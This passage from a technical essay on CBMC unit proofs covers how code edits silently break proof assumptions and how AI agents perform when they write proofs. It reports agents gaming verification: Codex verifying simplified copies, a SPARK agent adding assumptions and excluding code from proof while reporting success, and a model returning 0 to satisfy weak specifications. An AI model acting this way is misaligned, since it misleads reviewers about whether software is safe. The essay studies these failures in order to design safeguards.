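This code is safe because `i % n` is always less than `n`. But a 16-byte message now needs 32 passes, and the bound of 17 allows only 16, so the run fails until someone raises the bound to 33.

The agent might write the second pass as a separate loop instead. CBMC numbers loops by their position in the function, so if the new loop comes after the original, it is `load.1` and the option `--unwindset load.0:17` doesn't apply to it. CBMC then keeps unrolling it until someone stops the run. If the new loop comes first, it becomes `load.0` and gets the bound, and the original loop has none. In projects that use the starter kit described in CBMC's training guide, both cases fail quickly, because the kit gives every unlisted loop a bound of 1 and keeps unwinding assertions on.

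Suppose `load` writes each byte by calling `put(dst, i)`, and the agent moves `put` from `load.c` to `util.c`. The command doesn't list `util.c`, so CBMC reports a failure at the call. Before version 6.0, the proof would have passed for a buffer of any size, because all the writes happen in `put`, whose code CBMC would not have checked.

Two details of a project's build can hide this edit even though the proof hasn't changed. The first is a goto-instrument option that generates bodies for missing functions. According to the CProver manual, the user supplies a pattern that the function names must match. If a project already uses a broad pattern for other missing functions, `put` gets a generated body as well, and CBMC doesn't report it as missing. If the project chose the kind of body that marks a function as never returning, CBMC discards every execution that calls `put`.

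The second is a missing header. If the build does include `util.c` but `load.c` lacks a declaration of `put`, CBMC may ignore the body of `put` without reporting it. The documentation of TF-RMM, a firmware project, describes this problem as difficult to find from CBMC's output alone. The project also compiles its harnesses with GCC, which can flag the missing declaration. Its installation example uses CBMC 5.95.1, so newer versions may behave differently.

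### Four edits that still pass

An agent that adds support for 32-byte messages may change only the real `read_count`, which causes the silent violation described in the first section. If the agent also enlarges every caller's buffer to 32 bytes, the program will be safe, but the proof will still cover only messages of up to 16 bytes, and nothing in its output will show that this limit is out of date.

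The new caller with an 8-byte buffer is the same case as `on_status` in the section on contracts. A project that reruns a proof only when one of the proof's source files changes wouldn't rerun it after either of these edits.

The build switch is easier to overlook in review because the edit is in `load.c` itself:

```c
#ifdef END_MARKER
    dst[n] = 0xFF;               /* after the loop */
#endif
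```

With a 16-byte message, this line writes to `dst[16]`. Unless the command contains `-D END_MARKER`, the preprocessor deletes the line before CBMC analyses the program. The proof of `load.c` then doesn't cover the line, although a reviewer who knows about the proof may assume that it does. The coverage report won't list the line as unreached, because CBMC calculates coverage from the compiled program.

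Proofs don't always use a product's own settings. The FreeRTOS kernel repository has no configuration file, so the training guide's tutorial takes a simplified one from a demonstration in another repository. A feature that a manufacturer turns on for its device could easily be off in that file.

For the interrupt, suppose `load` gets the count from a global variable:

```c
extern volatile size_t count;    /* belongs to uart.c */

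void load(uint8_t *dst) {
    if (count > 16)
        return;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < count; i++)
        dst[i] = 0;
}
```

At first, the main program sets `count` before calling `load`, and the code is safe. The agent then changes the interrupt handler for incoming data so that it updates `count` as bytes arrive. If the handler raises `count` from 10 to 20 after the size check, `load` writes past the buffer.

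Marking `count` as `volatile` doesn't help by itself. According to Ubuntu's manual page for version 6.1.1, CBMC by default assumes that such a variable stays the same between reads unless the program writes to it. `count` can start with any value because no file in the check defines it, and CBMC leaves such variables open, according to the CProver manual. The proof therefore covers every possible count at the start of `load` but still misses the overflow.

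### Conditions that only the callers enforce

The 8-byte caller causes an overflow because `load` relies on its callers to provide enough room. Sun and colleagues report this pattern in model-written code, typically in small public functions that read or write bytes.

In their `read_u32` example, the tool's first precondition required only that the pointer `p` not be null. CBMC found a counterexample in which `p` was valid but pointed to fewer than four bytes, so the read of `p[3]` failed. No caller in the program could pass such a pointer, so the tool tightened the precondition to require at least four readable bytes, and the proof passed.

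Sun and colleagues distinguish active bugs, which some existing call can trigger, from latent bugs, which need a call that nobody has written yet. The first counterexample shows at most a latent bug in `read_u32`. The precondition in the function's proof describes what the callers did when the tool examined them. If an agent later adds a caller that passes a two-byte tag, the bug becomes active, but the proof of `read_u32` still passes.

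The training guide recommends that functions check their own inputs and return an error code, partly because the harness then needs fewer assumptions. If `read_u32` also took the buffer's length, it could reject the two-byte tag, but it would still have to assume that the length is correct.

People have written C this way for decades, and C's own `memcpy` can't check whether its destination is large enough. Sun and colleagues don't count how often the pattern occurs or compare models' code with human code, so their observation doesn't show that models do it more than people.

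### What a model checker found in VibeOS

VibeOS, the source of `read_u32`, has about 15,000 lines of C, written with substantial help from a language model. Sun and colleagues analysed 600 of its functions with their tool, BMC-Agent, which reported 43 candidate bugs. Manual review confirmed 21 of them, in 13 functions.

They also ran FM-Agent, an earlier tool that relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver. It reported 120 candidates, of which 20 were real.

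| Kind of bug | BMC-Agent | FM-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow, truncation or a bad shift | 13 | 11 |
| Out-of-bounds access or invalid pointer | 7 | 2 |
| Packet length used without a check | 1 | 1 |
| Broken documented contract or wrong order of steps | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 21 | 20 |

Many of the bugs BMC-Agent found were in code that handles outside data. For example, the function that adjusts addresses in a newly loaded program can write past the memory set aside for it. The network code subtracts from a packet's length without checking it, so the result can wrap around to a huge number.

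The zero in the fourth row reflects what CBMC checks by default. FM-Agent found an audio driver function that returns 0, meaning success, after part of the audio has failed to play. This violates the function's contract but not memory safety. Together, the two tools found confirmed bugs in 29 of the 600 functions, and only four of those were found by both.

These figures are limited evidence about silent violations. Sun and colleagues counted a bug only if it was concrete and reachable from a real boundary of VibeOS, and they left out reports that needed extra assumptions about helper functions. The 21 therefore exclude most latent bugs like the `read_u32` one. They also studied only one version of the code, so their results can't show whether later edits broke anything.

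VibeOS also has no human-written equivalent to compare it with. BMC-Agent found many bugs in code that people have developed for years, too, including 32 in the bootloader U-Boot. By late November 2026, Linux maintainers had accepted 14 fixes based on its reports, mostly for drivers that mishandle clocks or power when an operation fails. We can't turn these counts into rates without knowing how much code the tool searched in each project.

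### AI-written and human-written code under the same checks

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using human and model solutions to the same 851 programming-contest problems. The solutions are in C++, which has the same memory-safety problems as C. People wrote 1,695 of them, and three open-weight models generated another 7,223: Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. These models are small and old by late 2026 standards.

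Mahmud and colleagues first ran the programs with sanitizers, compiler options that make a program report memory errors and overflows as they happen. The sanitizers caught an error in 9.3% of the AI programs and 2.6% of the human ones. Part of this gap comes from the choice of programs. The human solutions had all been accepted in contests, while only 19% of the tested AI programs passed every available test. After adjusting for test results, they still found that the odds of an error were roughly twice as high in AI code. But among programs that passed every test, the error rate was 3.6% for human programs and 1.8% for AI programs.

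By contrast, ESBMC found violations in a larger share of the human-written programs (60.1%) than of the AI-written ones (56.9%), among programs for which it reached a verdict. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the odds of failing were about a quarter lower for the AI-written programs.

The reason may be how ESBMC handles input rather than who writes safer code. ESBMC lets the input take any value, while contest problems guarantee that it stays within limits, and many solutions rely on that guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a program computes `n - 1`, and ESBMC reports an overflow for the most negative `int`, which a contest would never supply. So people also leave safety conditions out of their code. ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, and on a much larger share of human ones than AI ones, so the difference between 60.1% and 56.9% shouldn't carry much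 weight.

Mahmud and colleagues cite older figures from two large collections of AI-written C programs. ESBMC flagged 51% of the programs in FormAI as vulnerable, and at least 62% of those in its successor. Neither collection included human-written programs for comparison.

In 99 cases, ESBMC reported success for a program in which a sanitizer had caught an error. One of these programs, written by Gemma, counts the passes of a loop in an `int`. For large inputs, the loop runs more than two billion times and the counter overflows. Mahmud and colleagues had set a bound of 10 and turned unwinding assertions off, so ESBMC checked too few passes to reach the overflow. The proof of `load` with a bound of 10 has the same gap, but in this program the bug was real and a test had already triggered it.

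*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares a much larger set of code, 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. Each pair has a human function from an open-source project and a version that a model wrote from the accompanying comments. The models' code had more security warnings, and more severe ones, than the human code in Python and Java, but fewer high-severity memory-safety warnings in C.

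That result is encouraging but limited. The warnings come from static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns but doesn't prove anything. The models' functions were also about half as long as the human ones, which left less room for errors, and they may have handled fewer of the special cases that real projects need. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks chosen because they tend to cause problems, and about a third of its functions had security findings.

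Taken together, these studies don't support a general claim that models write less safe C than people do. But they test new, mostly self-contained code, whereas each of the four silent edits to `load` changes something in one place and breaks an assumption recorded somewhere else.

### Agents and human maintainers

CBMC gives the same answer whether an agent or a human maintainer makes an edit. The two can differ only in how often they make edits like these four and how often someone notices.

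There is good evidence that people make them too. The training guide calls false assumptions about real callers one of the most common ways for a proof to go wrong. In several cases, runtime checks copied from proofs also showed that other projects were calling verified functions with invalid arguments.

An agent has some advantages over a human maintainer, who may not have opened the proof directory in a year. The agent can search for every caller of `load` in seconds and read the harness before each edit.

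However, a maintainer may remember things that nobody wrote down, such as why the stub stops at 16. An agent new to the repository has only the files it chooses to read. If the code depends on conditions that callers enforce but no comment mentions, the agent may not know to look for them.

Research on pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review, also gives some reason for concern. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) compares how often agents and people introduce breaking changes in new code and in maintenance. Its title suggests that agents do so less often than people in new code but more often in maintenance. The paper also cites an analysis of 470 pull requests by CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, which found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code. But a breaking change or an issue found in review doesn't necessarily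 mean that a proof assumption is false.

The number of edits an agent makes may matter more than how careful it is compared with a person. If an agent breaks an assumption as rarely per edit as a person does but makes ten times as many edits, the project ends up with ten times as many silent violations. Reviewers would also have less time for each edit.

### Edits under existing proofs

Two recent papers study what happens to a proof when the code it verifies changes. Both involve interactive theorem provers, in which a small trusted program checks every step of the proof.

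*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) starts with valid proofs in the Lean theorem prover and changes the program without changing its behaviour, for example by inverting a condition or moving code into a helper function. Some proofs then fail because they depend on how the code was written, and changing a single name repairs many of these. This is the opposite of a silent violation, because the program is still correct and the failed proof takes time to fix but doesn't mislead anyone.

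In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), the program's behaviour did change. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, which reclaims memory a program no longer uses. Its original proof didn't cover data that a program can modify after creating it. Such modifications can make an older object point to a younger one, which breaks an invariant the proof relied on. OpenAI's coding agent Codex repaired the proof under human supervision.

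Codex could work on that problem because the false assumption was part of the theorem's proof, and the prover would reject the new version until someone resolved the assumption. CBMC does not check the stub for `read_count` against the real function, so when the real limit changes to 32, it reports no failure for an agent to repair.

No published study seems to have measured how often agents' edits silently violate the assumptions of existing CBMC proofs. Counting failed runs would miss these violations, because the proofs still pass. Researchers would have to give agents ordinary maintenance tasks in projects that already have unit proofs, then check every assumption in every harness against the changed program. They would need to do the same for human edits to find out whether agents are worse.

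## What goes wrong when the agent also writes the proof?

All seven edits left the human-written proof unchanged. An agent that writes the proof also chooses the assumptions, and it is usually told to make verification succeed. That is a poor target, because the agent can reach it just as well by narrowing the assumptions as by fixing the code.

Suppose the real `read_count` can return 20, the stub allows this, and the check of `load` fails with a write at index 16. Each edit in this table makes the next run succeed:

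| Edit | Is the program safe afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Add `&& i < 16` to the loop condition in `load` | yes |
| Lower the stub's limit to 16 | no |
| Declare `uint8_t dst[20]` in the harness | no |
| Lower the loop bound to 10 and turn the unwinding assertion off | no |
| Check a copy of `load` that always writes 16 bytes | no |

Only the first edit changes the program. The other four keep the bad execution out of the formula.

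A project can't forbid new assumptions, because engineers need them to remove false alarms. Lowering the stub's limit to 16 would be correct if the real function never returned more than 16, but CBMC would report the same result even if the function could return more.

Loop invariants don't have this problem, because the checker tests them. In the AutoSOUP paper, Amusuo and colleagues likewise write that most work on language models and verification accepts whatever the model wrote if the verifier succeeds. They say success isn't enough for a unit proof, because unjustified choices can produce it.

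### Codex without guidance

The same paper has the most direct test of an agent working alone. Amusuo and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex (using GPT-5.3-Codex with high reasoning effort) the 57 functions from Zephyr, RIOT and Contiki-NG that contained the 60 known vulnerabilities used to test AutoSOUP.

The prompt stated the purpose of a unit proof and listed five criteria: the proof should compile and check the intended function, finish within the available time and memory, cover as much reachable code as possible, avoid reporting false errors or hiding real ones, and be easy to maintain. It gave no advice on choosing the scope, the loop bounds or the environment model.

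Codex spent about ten minutes and 80 cents on each of 57 proofs. Only 18 (31.6%) were structurally valid, meaning that they compiled and checked the intended function. For most of the rest, Codex had failed to compile or verify the real code, and had written a simpler copy to verify instead. Its attempts on the real code failed because of missing build settings, incomplete environment models or loop bounds that started too high.

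The valid proofs covered an average of 57.8 lines, less than half of the code in their components. Amusuo and colleagues attribute this to restrictive assumptions, which often excluded states that the real program can reach.

Codex's proofs exposed 17 of the 60 vulnerabilities. The other 43 went unexposed for these reasons:

| Reason | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| CBMC ran out of time or memory | 17 |
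| Inaccurate environment model | 14 |
| Compilation error | 6 |
| Proof didn't check the intended function | 2 |
| Scope too small | 2 |
| The surrounding program already prevents the error | 1 |
| CBMC doesn't support this kind of error | 1 |

In 23 of these cases, CBMC ran out of resources or the proof didn't compile, so there was no verdict. The 14 inaccurate environment models are more worrying because their assumptions ruled out the states that trigger the bug, so CBMC could report success with the vulnerability still in the program.

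The 18 valid proofs can account for at most 21 vulnerabilities, since only three functions contained two. But 17 vulnerabilities were exposed and 14 were hidden by a bad environment model, 31 in total, so some of these must come from proofs that failed the structural test. This is possible because a simplified copy can still contain the bug.

People did better in the earlier study of unit proofs, but they worked on a different set of defects and spent far longer on each proof.

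### More "verified" properties from less code

CBMC counts vacuous results as verified properties, so an agent told to increase the share of verified properties could do so by making more of the code unreachable. In `load`, a stub for `read_count` that always returned 0 would be enough.

Codex's valid proofs reported an average of 465 verified properties out of 468. AutoSOUP's reported 370 out of 382, although they covered nearly twice as many lines. Amusuo and colleagues attribute Codex's higher count to properties in code that its proofs never reached.

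That can explain why so few of Codex's properties failed. It probably doesn't explain why Codex's proofs had more properties in total, because CBMC inserts a check whether or not any execution reaches it. The averages also cover different sets of functions, since far fewer of Codex's proofs were valid.

Sun and colleagues built a partial safeguard into BMC-Agent. The tool treats a successful result as inconclusive if the proof checked no conditions, which catches an empty proof but not one that checks only half the code.

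### A newer model with supervision

OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5.3-Codex, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with a current one. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) reports the closest newer result. An agent running on gpt-6-luna wrote CBMC harnesses for three functions in curl and libuv, two widely used C projects. Each function had once contained a bug that could violate an assertion already in its code.

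The agent could read the whole project but write only to a separate directory, and its harness had to compile against the original code. One automatic check tested whether each stub allowed everything the real function could do, and a second looked for false alarms caused by stubs that allowed too much.

The agent's harnesses exposed all three bugs. On the corrected code, CBMC proved the libuv function safe but reached no verdict on the two curl functions. The check for false alarms prevented 11 incorrect bug reports.

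Codex had often assumed too much. On a small practice example, gpt-6-luna tended to assume too little. Its harnesses covered all the real behaviour but were too loose to separate real errors from false ones. That is the safer mistake, but three bugs are too few to estimate a rate, and gpt-6-luna had help that Codex lacked. Shanmuganathan and colleagues also report that agents attempted prohibited operations, including changing the developers' assertions.

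### Silencing an Ada prover

Agents have also added assumptions to get past other verifiers. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote security software, along with its specifications and proofs, in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for formal proof. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results.

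SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, turns a program into *proof obligations*, conditions it must prove. In its first version of ML-KEM, an encryption algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, the agent couldn't prove some of them. It suppressed the failures with `pragma Assume`, SPARK's equivalent of `__CPROVER_assume`, and reported success.

Human review caught this, and the agent's instructions now forbid it. The agent then began marking code in many places with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes that code from proof. The CBMC equivalent would be shrinking the scope of the check instead of adding assumptions. A complete ban on the setting would be wrong, because some code, such as network socket handling, can't be written in SPARK. The project therefore still relies on written instructions and human review to prevent misuse.

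The project still succeeded in other ways. GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations, and Philipp estimates that one encryption module took six hours of supervision, while a junior developer would have needed about six weeks to write it.

### Specifications that ask too little

An agent doesn't need to add an assumption to pass verification if the specification is already weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small language model to write Dafny programs using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. A program earned the full reward if Dafny's verifier accepted it and a small one if it only compiled.

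The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1. Tan then looked at the outputs for five of these tasks and found that the model was taking advantage of the specifications. One task asked for the solution to a packing problem, but its specification required only that the result not be negative. The model's program was:

```
result := 0;
```

Another specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model just called it. Tan writes that the reward "optimized exactly the formal objective it was given". Five tasks are enough to establish that this happened, but too few to measure how much of the improvement it explains.

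Tan next removed the easiest tasks and those with weak specifications or obvious answers, and trained again. The reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A larger model, given up to four attempts per task and penalized for changing the specification or bypassing the verifier, did better. It solved 5.4% of the held-out tasks before training and 31.1% afterwards.

*SpecRL* (2026) uses similar precautions when training models to write specifications. It gives no reward to an output that contains an `assume` statement, changes the program, or gives a trivial specification such as `ensures true`. Without this rule, a trivial specification that passes could receive a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails.

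### Specifications that follow faulty code

Even without this kind of training, a model that reads a faulty program may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. Three models received a problem description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote specifications in ACSL, an annotation language for C. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that each program met its specification.

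If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a valid ACSL specification that the researchers' tests classified as faithful. The real share may be higher, especially for GPT-5.5, because the tests couldn't classify 303 of its specifications.

False successes were less common:

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed | Specification followed the faulty code | Specification too weak |
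|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 48 | 35 |

A correct program was about seven times as likely to pass as a wrong one with GPT-5.5, but less than twice as likely with GPT-5.4-mini, so a pass was stronger evidence of correctness with GPT-5.5.

One of the correct programs shows why specifications tend to follow the code. The problem is to count the cells in a shape that grows step by step, after `n` steps. The program returns `2*n*(n-1)+1`. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification with the same formula, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem, it defined the shape step by step, as the problem does. That specification was closer to the requirement, but the proof failed because it needed an induction argument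 that Frama-C couldn't find by itself.

Across all the correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed 36.6% of the time when it was given only the code and 25.2% when it was also given the problem. Copying the code is therefore an effective way to get a proof to pass, and it would work equally well if the formula were wrong. Sun and colleagues warn about the same risk with function contracts, which is why BMC-Agent analyzes a function's callers as well as its body.

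Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications after seeing Frama-C's output. This helped all three models on correct programs and two of them on wrong programs, but GPT-5.5's faithful specifications for wrong programs fell from 256 to 251. The researchers suggest that feedback can push a specification towards the faulty code, which is plausible, but a drop of five is weak evidence for it.

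The programs were short and their requirements unusually clear, which should have made the task easier than in industry. But the researchers had turned off the models' thinking mode, so the results may understate what these models can do.

### Agents that can't change the question

Agents do much better when someone else chooses the statement to prove. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs from existing libraries, kept the statements and asked Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, to write new proofs. Most of the work was in Coq, an interactive theorem prover.

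| Library | Statements proved |
|---|---|
| Core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs | 4,257 of 4,257 |
| RustBelt proofs about Rust's standard library | 217 of 217 |
| reglang, on regular languages | 318 of 318 |
| Parts of Iris not yet available in Lean | 72 of 72 |

An earlier system had proved only about one in eight of the reglang statements. On the core of Iris, the agent's first attempt succeeded 79.2% of the time, and no statement in any of the libraries needed more than 28 retries.

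The agent had no internet access and couldn't read the project's history. It may still have seen the Coq proofs in training, because Iris is public. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial one-line cases, the new proofs differ from the originals. The 72 Lean statements are better evidence, since nobody had proved them in Lean before, although Coq versions existed.

These results depended on the system rejecting unfinished proofs, new axioms, new imports and any change to the statements. Kan and colleagues explain that a reliable verifier isn't enough by itself, because an agent that can edit the file freely could get it accepted by deleting or weakening the statement to be proved.

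In a CBMC unit proof, the agent writes the line `n <= 16`, which is part of the statement being proved. The Coq results therefore suggest that an agent could do well at finding invariants for `load` if a person sets the contract, but they don't show that the agent would choose the right contract itself.

### Inability, misunderstanding, optimising or deceit

Suppose an agent writes `n <= 16` when the real limit is 20. It may have misread `read_count` or been unable to build a better model of it. It may have added the line only because doing so made the failure go away. Or it may have known the limit was false and meant to mislead the reviewer.

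Inability is the easiest cause to recognise. In 23 cases, Codex's proof didn't compile or CBMC ran out of resources, and Codex gained nothing from these failures. Codex also made many of the simplified copies because it struggled with the real code, but that doesn't explain why it then offered a copy as the finished proof.

The SPARK project has examples of misunderstanding. While writing code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed because no specification covered the formula. In a test against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the connection appeared to work until the first encrypted message failed. The correct order would have been no harder to prove, so the agent had nothing to gain from the mistake.

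A model may write a misled specification even when it can understand the problem. Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about a program in ordinary language. With this method, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and only 6.4% of the wrong ones in a subset of 557. It used more than four times as many tokens (units of text) as it did to write a specification, so the extra reasoning may explain much of the difference in results.

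Tan's experiment is the clearest case of optimising for success, because training selected outputs by their reward, and returning 0 isn't a serious attempt at a packing problem. The ML-KEM case also fits, because the agent added assumptions where proofs had failed and, after a rule prohibited this, excluded code from proof instead. In both cases, the model could have done this without recognising that it was doing anything wrong.

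None of these studies shows that an agent intended to mislead. The agent's report of success on ML-KEM comes closest, but GNATprove had accepted the file, so the report could have been careless. A record of the agent identifying an assumption as false and then telling the reviewer it was true would be stronger evidence. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) similarly calls an undeserved success on an AI benchmark an "unearned pass" and counts it as reward hacking only when there is enough evidence of deliberate exploitation.

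The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation applies to Codex's 14 inaccurate environment models. Knowing the order of the agent's edits would help only a little, because a careful engineer also adds assumptions after a failed check. It would be more useful to know whether the agent had read the real function first.

A simple experiment could test whether an agent misunderstands the code or changes its assumptions to make the proof pass. Researchers could give the agent two versions of `load`, one with a 20-byte buffer and one with a 16-byte buffer, and let the real `read_count` return up to 20 in both. If the agent writes `n <= 16` both times, it has probably misread `read_count`. If it writes `n <= 20` for the larger buffer and `n <= 16` for the smaller one, it can read the limit correctly but changes it when the proof would otherwise fail.

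## Can software make the agent justify its assumptions?

An agent working alone picks the scope, the loop bounds and the assumptions, and decides when the proof is good enough. AutoSOUP and BMC-Agent, two systems first published in May 2026, don't leave that last decision to the agent. In both, an ordinary program runs the process, gives a language model one small task at a time and tests each answer before using it. Some tests use a compiler or CBMC itself. Others only ask a language model a second question, and most of the remaining risk comes from these tests.

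### How AutoSOUP builds a proof

Amusuo and colleagues designed AutoSOUP to start with almost no assumptions and to add one only when CBMC reports an error that the assumption would rule out.

AutoSOUP chooses the scope by starting with the source file that contains the function under test. A model writes a first harness, in which numbers can take any value of their type and pointers lead to valid objects with arbitrary contents. The model also identifies the headers and compiler settings the file needs. A program then checks that the harness compiles, calls the right function and contains no other preconditions. Checking which function the harness calls guards against Codex's usual mistake of verifying a simplified copy.

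Functions in other files get stubs that return any value of the right type, so the stub for `read_count` starts with no limit on its return value. A stub that returns a pointer, however, always returns a valid one, because invalid pointers would give the solver many more cases to consider. This built-in assumption can hide a missing null check in the caller.

AutoSOUP then adds the files that define the missing functions, replacing the stubs with real code. It stops when CBMC exceeds its time or memory budget or the scope reaches a preset depth. If several files define a function with the same name, AutoSOUP picks the one whose path is most similar to the caller's. For FreeRTOS's `pvPortMalloc`, it may pick a different version from the one in the product.

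AutoSOUP starts loop bounds at the minimum. CBMC's coverage report shows which checks no execution has reached, and a model picks one of three explanations for each: a loop bound is too low, a build setting is missing, or a stub fails to write through a pointer. For the version of `read_count` that returns its count through a pointer, AutoSOUP would make the stub write an arbitrary count. It keeps a repair only if the code becomes reachable and total coverage doesn't fall.

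Even when CBMC reaches a check, a loop may need more passes before the check can fail. The model next looks at loops that CBMC hasn't fully unrolled and estimates the smallest bound that could expose a nearby error. For `load` with a 16-byte buffer, that bound is 17, because the seventeenth pass writes to index 16, one past the end. AutoSOUP accepts the new bound if it applies to the intended loop, CBMC can still finish, and coverage doesn't fall.

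A bound chosen this way might not cover the whole loop. If `read_count` can return 1,000, full unrolling takes 1,001 tests of the loop condition, but AutoSOUP can stop at 17. If the model classifies a loop as unable to affect any memory access, the bound stays at the minimum.

This happened in FreeRTOS's `prvCheckOptions`, which reads the options in a TCP packet. AutoSOUP left the function's loop at a bound of 2, enough for one pass, while FreeRTOS's engineers had used 41. Amusuo and colleagues couldn't see why the engineers chose such a high bound, since no memory access in their proof depended on it. A TCP header has room for at most 40 bytes of options, so 41 allows for forty one-byte options and the final check of the loop condition. The engineers' bound therefore probably covers every pass, while AutoSOUP's is sufficient only if the later passes don't matter.

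### Where the preconditions come from

After these steps, CBMC usually reports many errors, some of them from inputs that the real program never produces. Suppose `dst` has 16 bytes and CBMC finds a write at index 16. A model works backwards from the failed check. The write is safe only if `i < 16`, and the loop runs while `i < n`, so `n` must be at most 16. The stub supplies `n`, so the candidate assumption is `n <= 16`. AutoSOUP reruns CBMC with this assumption and keeps it for now if the error disappears and no coverage or checks are lost.

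An agent trying to silence a failure would do the same thing up to this point. But AutoSOUP then compares the assumption with the real `read_count`. For an assumption about an argument, it looks at the function's call sites instead.

| Candidate | Real function returns up to | What AutoSOUP does |
|---|---|---|
| `n <= 16` | 16 | keeps the assumption |
| `n <= 10` | 16 | loosens it, because 11 to 16 are safe too |
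| `n <= 16` | 20 | reports a memory error |

Amusuo and colleagues write the comparison as ψ ⊨ φ, where φ is the precondition and ψ stands for the conditions that hold on a path to the call. The assumption is justified if ψ guarantees φ. A language model extracts ψ from the code and also judges, without a solver, whether φ follows. If the model misreads `read_count`, AutoSOUP records a false assumption, and no later step tests it. AutoSOUP can also miss a caller, because its call graph is unreliable for calls through function pointers.

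A passing proof can also hide a bug that AutoSOUP has already found. AutoSOUP adds the precondition even when it has just found that the real program violates it, so the proof in the table's last row passes. The bug appears only in AutoSOUP's report, so a team that keeps the harness but loses the report has no record of the violation.

### What AutoSOUP's checks achieved

Amusuo and colleagues ran AutoSOUP on the 57 functions they had given to Codex, once with a narrow scope and once with neighbouring files included. They also tried it on randomly selected functions that handle untrusted data.

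| | One file | Neighbouring files | Random functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 57 | 57 | 84 |
| Structurally valid proofs | 93% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Average time to generate | 2.2 hours | 6.1 hours | 45 minutes |
| Average model cost | $3.00 | $5.90 | $1.80 |
| Average CBMC run | 138 seconds | 249 seconds | 18 seconds |

A structurally valid proof can still rest on false assumptions, and checking whether it exposes known vulnerabilities is a better test of those assumptions. With the narrow scope, AutoSOUP exposed 40 of the 60 known vulnerabilities, compared with 17 for Codex alone and 25 for Seeker, an earlier verification tool that gives every loop a bound of 20. Inaccurate environment models caused AutoSOUP to miss two vulnerabilities and Codex to miss 14.

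AutoSOUP and the Codex test both used GPT-5.3-Codex, so the model doesn't explain the gap. Time might explain some of it, since Codex spent only about ten minutes on each proof. Model quality also matters. On 37 of the functions, AutoSOUP completed 78% of its proofs with the open model GLM-5 and 49% with MiniMax M2.5, which suggests that current models would do better than these figures.

AutoSOUP also reported 63 possible new errors with the narrow scope and 99 with the wider one. Amusuo and colleagues reviewed some of these and confirmed 20 vulnerabilities that an outsider could trigger, including nine out-of-bounds writes and seven out-of-bounds reads. The false alarm rate is unknown because they didn't review every report. Maintainers have fixed five of the 20 but treated four of those as ordinary bugs, reasoning that an attacker would first have to take over the application running on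 the device.

Snapshots after each stage show what each one contributes:

| Stage | Lines covered | Checks that pass | Preconditions on variables | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 94 | 76% | 0.04 | 6 minutes | $0.30 |
| Loop bounds | 140 | 71% | 0.07 | 40 minutes | $0.74 |
| Preconditions | 116 | 99% | 3.4 | 142 minutes | $2.60 |

Raising the loop bounds exposes more code and more failures. The pass rate then climbs from 71% to 99%. AutoSOUP doesn't change the program, so the new assumptions must account for most of that increase. The value of a pass therefore depends heavily on the stage in which a model judges the callers. The drop in covered lines is harder to interpret, because AutoSOUP rejects any precondition that reduces coverage. The average component is also smaller in the last row, so some of the larger components may never have finished.

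The assumptions are at least readable. AutoSOUP's proofs of 20 FreeRTOS functions contained 141 preconditions on variables, and the engineers' proofs contained 108. All but nine of the 141 required a pointer to be non-null or a variable to stay within a fixed limit. For `prvCheckOptions`, AutoSOUP's proof set the same minimum packet length as the engineers' proof. It also assumed that a packet's recorded length never exceeds the size of its buffer, which is true only if earlier code has checked the length.

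### How BMC-Agent proposes and tests contracts

AutoSOUP builds a proof for one chosen function. BMC-Agent covers a whole codebase by giving each function a contract and using the contracts as stubs, so the solver handles one function at a time. Sun and colleagues describe a division of labour in which agents propose and solvers verify.

BMC-Agent starts with functions that have no callers and works down to the helpers. For each function, a model reads the code and its callers, then proposes a precondition and a postcondition in a small language that translates directly into CBMC's assumptions and assertions. A parser rejects anything outside that language.

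The model also chooses which of CBMC's arithmetic checks to turn on. In a Realtek network driver, the checks for unsigned and pointer overflow exposed a size calculation that wraps around. A user with network administration rights could exploit the wraparound to read and write device registers outside the permitted range.

When CBMC finds a counterexample, BMC-Agent tests whether it could happen in the real program:

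- It traces the bad input back through the callers to see whether they can supply it.
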